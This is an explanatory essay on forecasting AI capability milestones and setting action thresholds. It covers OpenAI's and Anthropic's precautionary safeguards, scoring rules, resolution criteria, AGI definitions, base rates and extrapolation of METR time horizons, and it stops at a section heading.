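# Setting probabilities and action thresholds for AI capability milestones

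## Milestones, degrees of belief and the decision to act

A capability milestone is a stated level of AI ability whose arrival would change what someone ought to do. One example is the ability to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. A company needs much tighter security around a model that has this ability than around one that doesn't. People usually have to decide how to respond to a milestone before anyone can show that the ability exists, so they have to act on a probability. They need forecasting to set that probability and decision theory to choose how high it must be before they pay for protection.

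OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in August 2026, after a few days of internal tests on Astra, a model it was developing, had shown large gains in programming and cybersecurity. The company's rulebook for dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a High and a Critical level for cyber ability. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them with no human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Earlier models had reached High at most. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

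Without waiting to find out, it ordered isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also set up automatic monitoring of all Astra's work as an agent and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security rules.

The precautions delayed training and used a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, lists a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, on the newest models meant for release. The largest planned training run of that type was still on hold. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Some of this was a response to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a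 platform that hosts AI models, in which Astra had no part. On September 3 the company released the model, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that it met the Critical threshold. By the company's own assessment, then, the precautions were needed, though nobody knew that on August 7.

### Arrival and detection

In August, OpenAI was uncertain whether a model it already had met the milestone. People often confuse this uncertainty about detection with uncertainty about arrival, which concerns when a model will first reach the milestone. The two call for different evidence.

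Eight months earlier, in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), OpenAI had committed to planning as though each new model could reach the High capability level. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into practice systems, had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI relied on this trend because the models it was planning for did not exist yet and could not be tested.

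When the AI company Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had difficulty determining whether the model had reached one of its capability milestones. That milestone is the ability to give people with only a basic scientific or technical education substantial help in getting, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had tested its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and concluded that it did not need the stronger safeguards, but Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the stand-in tasks used in testing. Anthropic switched the safeguards on without having settled the question, and kept the option of removing them if it found that the model had not reached the milestone. It wanted the protections ready before it needed them, and it expected to need practice in getting them right.

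A probability of arrival needs a date. One person can consistently put 10% on a milestone arriving by the end of next year and 60% on it arriving within ten years. A probability of detection has no date, and more testing can change it within days. But a model that fails a test might have passed with better tools or instructions, so a milestone can arrive well before anyone detects it. A forecaster who waits for the announcement will then date it too late.

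### Probability as a price

A gambler can check the probability of a six by rolling the die many times, but next year will happen only once, and there was only one Astra. The probability in such one-off cases is a subjective probability, a person's degree of belief that something will happen, given as a number from 0 to 1.

The classic way to measure a person's degree of belief is to ask what price she would put on a bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* traces this method to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. For example, a ticket might pay $100 if some AI model reaches a certain milestone by the end of next year, and nothing otherwise. If she would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for $10, her probability is 0.10, or betting odds of 9 to 1 against.

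Prices of this kind have to be consistent with one another. Suppose she puts 10% on company A being the first to reach the milestone next year and 10% on company B being first, but only 15% on "A or B". A bettor sells her the two separate tickets for $10 each and buys the combined ticket from her for $15. If A or B comes first, the $100 he owes her and the $100 she owes him cancel, and if neither does, nobody owes anything, so she loses $5 in every case. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they have proved that nobody can make one against a person whose prices obey the ordinary rules of probability.

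The betting definition has well-known weaknesses. A person may refuse to bet or bet insincerely, or her opinion may be so vague that she would buy only at $5 and sell only at $20. The event she bets on may also make the payoff worth less to her. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Bets on the gravest AI milestones partly share this problem. The usual fix is to ask what price she considers fair, whether or not she would place the bet.

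A larger problem is that someone can avoid a Dutch book and still be very confident in absurd claims. Avoiding one makes her probabilities consistent with each other, but she needs something else to make them fit the world.

### Calibration and scores

That tie is calibration. According to Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives a 30% probability happen, in the long run, 30% of the time. Weather forecasters were checking their calibration decades earlier. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, grouped 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 7% of the time when the forecast was below 20%, but only half the time when it was 80% or more. The forecasts were informative, since rain was more likely when the stated probability was higher, but anyone using them would have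 needed to lower the high ones.

Calibration is a weak test by itself. In another of Brier's examples rain fell on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, and no help at all to someone deciding when to carry an umbrella. A good measure has to give credit both for calibration and for telling one occasion from another, and Brier proposed one. In its common modern form, for a forecast probability p and an outcome y that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the Brier score is

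(p − y)²

and lower is better. (Brier added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his own version runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly double.) On the modern scale the constant 30% forecast earns 0.21, and the actual forecasts for those ten occasions earn about 0.10.

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The two scores differ most when a forecaster gives a near-zero probability to something that then happens.

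| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it happens | Brier, if it does not | Logarithmic, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

When an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance does only a little worse under the Brier score than one who gave it 10%, but twice as badly under the logarithmic score. A forecast of zero would have received an infinite logarithmic penalty.

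Both scores are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting what she believes. If she believes 10% and reports 10%, her expected Brier score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.090. Reporting 1% worsens it to 0.098, and reporting 30% worsens it to 0.130. Scoring by the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, is enough to lose this property. Her expected score would then be 0.18 if she reported 10% and 0.10 if she reported zero, so she would do better by reporting zero than by reporting her belief.

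Two proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*), so propriety alone does not settle which score to use. Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site, uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. Lower is better on both. If one of twenty milestones arrives, a forecaster who gave each of them 1% has an average Brier score of 0.049 and beats a colleague who gave each of them 12%, who scores 0.052. On the logarithmic score, the colleague does better, with 0.227 against 0.240. The logarithmic score seems the better guide for milestones that are unlikely and would matter enormously, because the difference between 1% and 12% could easily decide whether someone prepares.

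All of this requires a set of forecasts with known outcomes, which the largest milestones do not provide. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that nobody can score forecasts of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) until it arrives. They add that good calibration on short, precise questions may not carry over to long, vague ones.

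### Four ways a decision can turn out

Whoever decides has two options, and the milestone is either there or not. That makes four outcomes.

| | Milestone reached | Milestone not reached |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | Hit: the safeguards cost money and were needed | False alarm: the safeguards cost money and were not needed |
| **Do not act** | Miss: the danger is there and the safeguards are not | Correct restraint: no cost and no harm |

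The same table works for arrival, with "reached by the date in question" in the column headings. OpenAI's decision on Astra was a hit. Anthropic could not say at launch whether its decision on Opus 4 was a hit or a false alarm.

False alarms have downsides. Anthropic expected its new filters to use somewhat more computing power and occasionally affect legitimate questions. When a government raises the alarm, the effects spread further. Sarma and colleagues list compliance burdens that favour big firms over start-ups, limits on defensive uses of AI, and research that nobody pursues and so nobody can count. By contrast, a miss tends to be visible, and people can trace it to whoever failed to prepare. The authors draw opposite lessons from this contrast. One is to prepare early, since much of the preparation keeps its value even if the milestone comes decades later. The other is to be suspicious,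 because a vivid enough catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending.

A false alarm also doesn't prove that the decision was bad. If Astra had turned out to fall short of Critical, OpenAI would still have made the same choice on August 7, because it would have had the same evidence. A well-calibrated company that acts every time it gives a milestone a 20% probability will raise a false alarm four times out of five. Whether that policy is sensible or wasteful depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

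### Who decides, and what they can do

Developers see the test results first and can act on them most directly, by adding safeguards, delaying a release or stopping training. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level needs them during development, which is why the August decision could not wait for a launch date. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends the safeguards. OpenAI's top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The people who weigh a false alarm against a miss therefore work for the company that would bear the losses from a false alarm, while the harm from a miss could fall largely on outsiders.

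Regulators can change that balance by requiring some precautions by law. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Governments can also build the expertise to test models themselves. Sarma and colleagues think governments should tie security rules to demonstrated ability, since a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone is selling it. They think policy on jobs can wait until effects appear in the labour market.

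Research funders can pay for safety work, and for better tests and forecasts, which reduce uncertainty for everyone else. Individuals have fewer options. They can choose what to study, which job to take and how much to save. They cannot test an unreleased model, so their decisions depend almost entirely on when a capability arrives.

These people can accept the same forecast and still act differently. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a government official and a venture capitalist may weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. Sarma and colleagues also doubt that a probability alone is much use to any of these people. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a given measure would change that chance, so they ask for conditional forecasts of how likely the event is with the measure and without it. They also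 advise planners to spend less effort on precise probabilities and more on plausible, serious scenarios, as defence ministries do when they prepare for wars they think unlikely.

The advice on conditional forecasts is sound. The advice on scenarios helps an agency choose what to think about, but not what to fund when money is short. An agency that can afford to prepare for only three of ten contingencies has to rank them, and the ranking has to take into account how likely each one is. If the agency writes down its probabilities, other people can dispute them and later score them.

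## Wording a milestone so that it can be settled

Other people can dispute and score a probability only if they know exactly which event it refers to. "AI will match human experts by 2040" can't be given a probability until someone specifies which experts, at what work, and who will check. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the corresponding date was 2116. They take the second question to require that firms use the machines, which would explain some of the 69-year gap, but probably not all of it, since an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. A planner who heard only one of the two dates would have badly misjudged what researchers believed.

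Forecasters also misunderstand each other because a capability can exist inside one company long before it changes the economy. Productivity gains across American manufacturing appeared two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. A computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

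### The parts of a usable question

A forecast's resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. They need a measure, a level that counts, a deadline, a judge, and a fallback in case the measure disappears. Without them, two honest people could disagree about whether the same model can break into well-defended computer systems without human help. A usable version of this milestone might read: "Before January 1, 2028, will a named government institute report that an AI model took control of the institute's hardest practice network, without human help, in at least five of ten attempts? If the institute stops publishing such tests, three named security researchers will decide from the public evidence."

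Forecasters can misread a measure even when it looks precise. In a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, 421 people forecast developments in 2025. One question was about the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning the latest month's revenue times twelve. If a company's monthly revenue climbs steadily from $1 billion in January to $3 billion in December, its annualized revenue in December is $36 billion, but its total for the year is only $24 billion. Epoch AI, a research organisation that analysed the results, read the 33 explanations that respondents had written. Nine clearly used annualized revenue, two used the full-year total, and the other 22 were too vague to classify.

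xAI then complicated the measure further by acquiring the social network X, which brought in revenue that had nothing to do with AI. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) said in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they would estimate how much of the combined revenue came from AI. They also did not count the 71.7% that OpenAI's o3 model scored on a set of programming problems, because they accepted only single attempts and took it to be the best of five.

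Announcements can lag, so whoever writes a question has to choose whether the ability must exist by the deadline or be public by then.

Questions often fail because they have no fallback for missing data. According to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), the forecasting site Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions, meaning it closed them without an answer. The paper's AI system wrote 1,499 questions and settled them some months later. An expert checked 100 of these and found three that needed annulling, all because data was missing. In one case a US government shutdown had halted the data collection, and in the other two the sources that the question allowed did not publish the figure.

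The automated judge caught only one of the three. Copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro did most of the judging, and on their own they would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions. They tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the rules allowed the source.

### How one expert panel defines AGI

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. The eighth wave, which ran in April and May 2026, included a full definition of AGI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a system counts if it is commercially available and does two things:

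- It outperforms the 90th-percentile human professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This is a high standard, mainly because of the word "every". A system that beat nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants but fell short of good air traffic controllers would fail. Fixing the standard at 2025 keeps it from rising as professionals get better with AI help. The cost limit is generous. If a professional's work on a task costs $100, the AI may cost up to $500, so AGI could exist under this definition and still be too expensive to replace anyone. The AI must also be commercially available, so a model that a company keeps to itself would not count.

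The question counts AGI as existing once more than half of the panelists agree that it does. This way, a question that runs to 2100 doesn't depend on a test that models may outgrow in two years. But the panel would have to survive for decades, and its members might not agree that AGI exists until well after AI has the ability. Panelists can also interpret the same words very differently. When an earlier wave included a "slow progress" scenario for 2030, some panelists thought AI had already reached that level, while an outside critic thought the scenario came close to AGI.

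The median expert gave an 80% probability that a majority would agree before 2100 that AGI had arrived. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. These dates apply only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates the forecast. Multiplying the 50% chance by 2050 by 0.8 gives an overall probability of 40%.

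| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures the overall chance reaches 50% only in about 2057. (This is approximate, since the expert with the median probability need not be the one with the median date.)

When a panel is the judge, the share of panelists expected to choose an outcome can also be mistaken for the probability of that outcome. An earlier LEAP question asked what share of panelists would pick each of three scenarios as the best match for 2030. The institute at first presented the average answer for the fastest scenario, 23%, as that scenario's probability, but later corrected its description. A forecaster who was certain that 23% of the panel would pick the scenario would have given the same answer as one who was only guessing. The AGI question avoids this problem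 by asking directly for the probability of a majority.

### Looser definitions, earlier dates

Forecasters on Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. In 2026, their median date for the first "general AI" system was November 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Their median for "weakly general AI" was September 2027.

*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) requires a single system to pass several tests. It must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges ask it difficult questions and try to tell it from a human. It must also assemble a model car with a robot's help and reach set scores on question-answering and coding benchmarks. The "weakly general" version includes an easier Turing test and a test of language comprehension. A system could pass all these tests and still be worse than a good professional at most office jobs.

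Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting platforms tend towards early dates because they narrow a milestone to criteria that someone can verify, and a narrower milestone is easier to reach. That is probably part of the explanation, but the Metaculus definition is stricter than LEAP's in at least one respect, because its model car task requires skill with physical objects, which LEAP leaves out.

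The AI Digest survey's result is harder to explain by wording. Its respondents gave a median date of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence, which the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines as AI being better than humans at every cognitive task. This looks stricter than LEAP's definition, yet the date is twenty years earlier. Epoch AI describes the same question as covering every task, apparently including robotics, which would make it stricter still. The survey recruited mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, so it probably drew people who already expected fast progress. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that people who share a definition and look at the same data still disagree substantially.

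Fixed criteria make changes of mind visible. In October 2025, the Metaculus date for "general AI" was October 2033. It later moved to 2030, and since the tests stayed the same, the change must have come from new beliefs or new forecasters.

### The persuasion question

In its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It rated each from Low to Critical. Persuasion was rated Medium when AI Digest asked in its survey whether OpenAI would report a system rated High or above, before safeguards, by the end of 2025. The median respondent gave this a 40% chance. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI* shows a forecast of 15% for the same question.

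The question had a measure, a level, a deadline and a judge, but no workable rule for what to do if OpenAI changed its ratings, which it did on April 15, 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) kept only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and chose to handle it through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out this removal. The survey's organisers had to close the question without an answer, so neither the 40% nor the 15% will be scored.

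The same rewrite could have made the question on CBRN threats impossible to settle, because the new framework tracked only biological and chemical abilities and left nuclear and radiological ones for further research. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave that question unsettled too. It eventually resolved as "yes" because, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old standard of giving meaningful help to people with basic training. Lifland, who made the decisions, presumably found the new category close enough to the old one to carry the question over. The persuasion category had no successor, but a fallback could still have settled that question, for instance by having three named outsiders apply the 2023 wording to the public evidence.

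Even with a fallback, a low forecast would not have reliably meant that the respondent expected models to stay unpersuasive, because the question was about what OpenAI would report. Someone who expected very persuasive models but doubted that the company would admit to having one should also have given a low probability. Many respondents reasoned this way about a cybersecurity benchmark, expecting developers to keep quiet about high scores.

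### Proxies

Most usable questions are about a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the decision-maker cares about. Benchmarks are the most common proxies. RE-Bench, from the testing organisation METR, has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 0 is the starting code's result and 1 is a human expert's. By the end of 2025 the best AI score was 1.13. That was fairly easy to settle, although the score covers only five of the seven problems.

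It would be a mistake to conclude that AI could by then do the work of AI researchers. Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's tasks are tidy and give clear feedback, while real research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. A forecaster who wants to get from the score to the milestone needs two further probabilities:

P(milestone) = P(score) × P(milestone, given the score) + P(no score) × P(milestone, given no score)

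Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that a model will reach a certain benchmark score. She thinks the milestone has a 20% chance if the model reaches that score and a 2% chance if it doesn't. Her probability for the milestone is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 18%. Using 90% instead would overstate it by a factor of about five. A good record on benchmark questions is evidence about the accuracy of her 90% estimate, but not her 20% estimate.

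Officials care about real-world harm, but a milestone based on it is hard to settle. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave 62%, and the median superforecaster 70%, to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. If criminals use a chatbot to write part of the software that shuts down a hospital, the event is "AI-driven" only if they would have failed without the chatbot, which investigators may never learn. Officials who waited for a clear case would also be acting only after people had died.

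### Choosing a proxy when an action depends on it

A company that needs six months to secure its model weights against professional thieves could use these questions to choose a trigger for starting the work.

1. Would the trigger come early enough? The lead time, meaning how long a protective measure takes to work once someone has ordered it, is six months here. A successful theft is excellent evidence of danger and useless as a trigger.
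2. How much would crossing it change the probability of the milestone? If the company would put that probability at 20% after a high score and 15% after a low one, the benchmark hardly matters, however cleanly it settles.
3. Who controls the measure? A developer that would have to pay for the safeguards has a reason to redefine the test or to delay reporting the result. An outside tester is better, or at least a rule that keeps the old definition in force until the question closes.
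4. Will it last until the deadline? Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that models score near the maximum and the test stops telling them apart. Models may also have seen the answers in training.

No single proxy is likely to do well on all four. A sensible compromise is to let a cheap benchmark trigger a slower, more realistic test, and let that test trigger the expensive safeguards. The company should write down its response to each result beforehand, because otherwise it can argue about what a score means after seeing it.

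Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for governments that plan on AGI arriving late. The first is AI completing several-week software projects on its own. An agency could turn this into a usable question by specifying the projects, the required success rate and who will judge the results. Researchers already measure something similar with time horizons, the length of task that an AI can complete. The second trigger is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. This is closer to what governments worry about, but "substantially" has no agreed measure, and AI companies hold most of the evidence.

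## Building a probability from trends, base rates and models

Once a forecaster has a question that can be settled, she can estimate a probability from how often similar things have happened, from a current trend, or from a model of what drives that trend. These methods can give very different answers, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how closely the future will resemble the past.

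### Base rates and hazard rates

A base rate is the frequency of an event in similar past cases. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven problems, the Millennium Prize problems. By the end of 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Each year that one problem stays open counts as one problem-year. The record is therefore one solution in about 157 problem-years. With six problems left, the rate is 6/157, or 0.038 solutions a year.

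This is a hazard rate, the chance per year that something happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard rate h stays constant, the probability that the event has happened by time t is

P(by t) = 1 − exp(−ht)

where exp(−ht) is the chance of getting through all t years without it. With h = 0.038, the probability that someone solves at least one more problem is about 4% within a year, 17% within five years and 32% within ten. The formula also works backwards. Someone who gives a milestone 50% within ten years has a hazard rate of ln(2)/10, or 0.069. She should then give it about 7% in the coming year, unless she has a reason to think that later years are likelier.

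The LEAP experts' overall probabilities for AGI, which rise from 20% by 2039 to 80% by 2100, imply a roughly constant hazard rate, meaning that AGI is about equally likely to arrive in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. Counting from 2026, the rate stays between 1.7% and 2.7% a year.

A milestone that has never happened has a base rate of zero, which is far too confident as a forecast. A common fix is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that hasn't happened in n years a probability of 1/(n + 2) for the next year. But the answer depends on when the count starts. If it starts in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, AGI gets 1/72, or 1.4%. If it starts in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, AGI gets 1/16, or about 6%.

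### Choosing a reference class

The group of past cases that supplies a base rate is its reference class, and every event belongs to many reference classes. At the start of 2026, for example, using famous mathematical problems as the reference class gave a 4% chance that someone would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. But by then these problems were also hard tests for AI, and leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years. If half of them do, a constant hazard rate would be ln(2)/2, or 0.35 per year, which gives a 29% chance.

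Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one of the six problems in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. One solution would not prove the 4% wrong, since events with a 4% chance do happen. But the hundreds of other solutions show that the old rate no longer applied, because there was now a new kind of problem-solver.

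A forecaster choosing a reference class should ask whether the process that produced the past cases is still at work. If she can't decide between two classes, she can weight them. For example, putting two-thirds of the weight on the history of mathematics and one-third on AI benchmarks would have given a probability of about 12%. A base rate is a reasonable starting point for AI milestones, but it ignores how close today's systems already are to reaching them.

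### What a time horizon measures

A trend takes that closeness into account. The best-known one uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs to do the task.

METR pays professionals with about five years of experience to attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of most tasks as the geometric mean of the professionals' times on successful attempts, which very slow attempts affect less than they would an ordinary average. An AI then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to show how the AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%.

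The horizon measures how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as the time an AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than humans, so a model with a two-hour horizon may work for much less than two hours. Success rates can also vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon of two hours doesn't mean the model has an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

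The longest horizons are the least certain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of 228 tasks in January, put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Only 31 of the tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. By May, METR was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable on these tasks.

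In November, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results and warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that needs judgment.

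### From doublings to dates

On April 20, 2026, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. LEAP asked its panelists when it would reach 8 hours. Since the horizon has grown exponentially, the natural unit of distance is the doubling:

log₂(8 / 1.5) ≈ 2.4 doublings

The date then depends on how long a doubling takes. METR's estimates differ by more than a factor of two, depending on how far back the fitted data go.

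| Models included | Doubling time | 8 hours reached |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | August 2027 |
| From 2023 | 131 days (interval 107 to 161) | March 2027 (January to May) |
| From 2024 | 89 days | November 2026 |

METR calculated these figures for the 50% horizon and finds very similar trends at 80%. The dates may be slightly late, because METR plots models by release date and the model that held the record in April came out somewhat earlier.

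To turn the dates into a probability, the forecaster treats the doubling time as uncertain. Suppose her median is 131 days, with a 10% chance that it is below 89 days and a 10% chance that it is above 196. On a logarithmic scale, these three numbers fit a bell curve almost exactly. She wants the probability that the horizon will reach 8 hours by the end of 2026. That leaves 255 days for 2.4 doublings, so the doubling time can be at most 106 days. Under her curve, the probability of a doubling time that short is 24%.

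Less than three weeks after the April baseline, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That left only 1.4 doublings. Restarting the forecast from that model, with a doubling time of 131 days, moves the date from March 2027 to early November 2026. But a forecaster who restarts from every new record tends to predict dates that are too early, because a record-holder is often a model that was unusually good for its time or scored high by chance. It's safer to fit the line to all the leading models, so the new one raises it only a little.

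### Choosing a scale

Counting in doublings assumes that going from 1.5 hours to 3 is as hard as going from 4 to 8. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) checked this kind of assumption using the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. It found that tasks barely get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Above 30 minutes, each doubling adds roughly the same difficulty, so our forecaster can count in doublings from 1.5 to 8 hours. She should be more careful with growth rates from the years when models were moving through the 2-to-30-minute range.

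Percentage scores need a different scale because they can't go above 100%. A straight line through 10% last year and 20% this year reaches 110% in nine years. The usual remedy is to convert each score p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), extend the line on that scale, and convert back. The step from 10% to 20% is 0.81 in log-odds. Adding 0.81 every year gives the following forecast.

| Years from now | Straight line in percent | Straight line in log-odds |
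|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 36% |
| 2 | 40% | 56% |
| 3 | 50% | 74% |
| 5 | 70% | 94% |

Benchmark scores usually rise slowly near the bottom, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top, and log-odds allow for this pattern. Todd says he failed to appreciate this in his early forecasts. He writes that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as one from 10% to 20%. That is nearly right in log-odds, where the steps are 0.71 and 0.81, while the step from 10% to 12% is only 0.20. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects 6% next year is likely to be far too low.

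*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way degrees Celsius do, so claims that progress is exponential or has stalled partly reflect the choice of measure. This is a good reason to distrust statements about how fast "capability" is growing. It matters less when forecasting a particular score, because a forecaster can test different scales on past data and keep the one that gave the best predictions.

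### Whether the trend will continue

Our forecaster's 24% assumes that the horizon keeps growing at a steady rate close to the rates METR has measured. She also has to allow for a change in that rate. METR found that an exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown since.

The argument for a bend is that companies can't keep expanding reinforcement learning as quickly as they have from a small base. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable part of spending on computing. After that, companies can expand it only about as fast as their total budgets grow.

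The trend could also speed up, mainly because AI increasingly helps with AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested whether progress had already sped up and found an acceleration in three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can easily check answers in those fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, so the acceleration might not extend to other work.

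Suppose the forecaster gives 60% to the trend holding, 25% to a slowdown that lengthens the median doubling time to a year, and 15% to a speed-up that shortens it to 89 days, with the same relative spread around each median. Her probability for each deadline is then the weighted average of its probabilities under the three scenarios.

| 8 hours by the end of | Slowest doubling that makes it | Trend holds | Trend bends | Trend speeds up | Combined |
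|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 106 days | 24% | under 1% | 71% | 25% |
| June 2027 | 181 days | 85% | 1% | 99% | 66% |
| December 2027 | 257 days | 99% | 13% | nearly 100% | 77% |

For the earliest deadline, the new possibilities nearly cancel each other out. For June 2027, about three-quarters of her remaining doubt comes from the 25% chance she gave to a bend in the trend, and for December 2027 nearly all of it does. Better measurements of the past doubling time would hardly reduce that doubt. She would learn more by finding out how much further companies can expand reinforcement learning.

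Taking a growth rate halfway between the slow trend and the fast one skips this step and gives a date that fits neither trend. A rate halfway between 89 and 196 days gives a date around the end of March 2027. If one of the two trends is the true one, the date is either November 2026 or August 2027, and someone who has to order safeguards needs to know both dates. Todd used a halfway rate in early 2025 because he couldn't tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, and his forecasts came out too slow.

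The LEAP forecasts look late next to these numbers. The median expert expected 8 hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. A doubling time of one year gives September 2028, so the superforecasters' date fits a trend that slows soon and sharply. The experts' date, if taken as mid-2030, would require an average doubling time of 21 months, more than three times METR's slowest estimate.

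The experts' short-term forecast also fits badly with their mid-2030 date for 8 hours. They expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling every 216 days, close to METR's long-run figure. Reaching 8 hours only in mid-2030 would then require the doubling time to rise to almost three years. Some panelists may have expected progress to slow sharply. More likely, many of them answered the two questions separately and never compared the answers.

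### Benchmark tasks and real work

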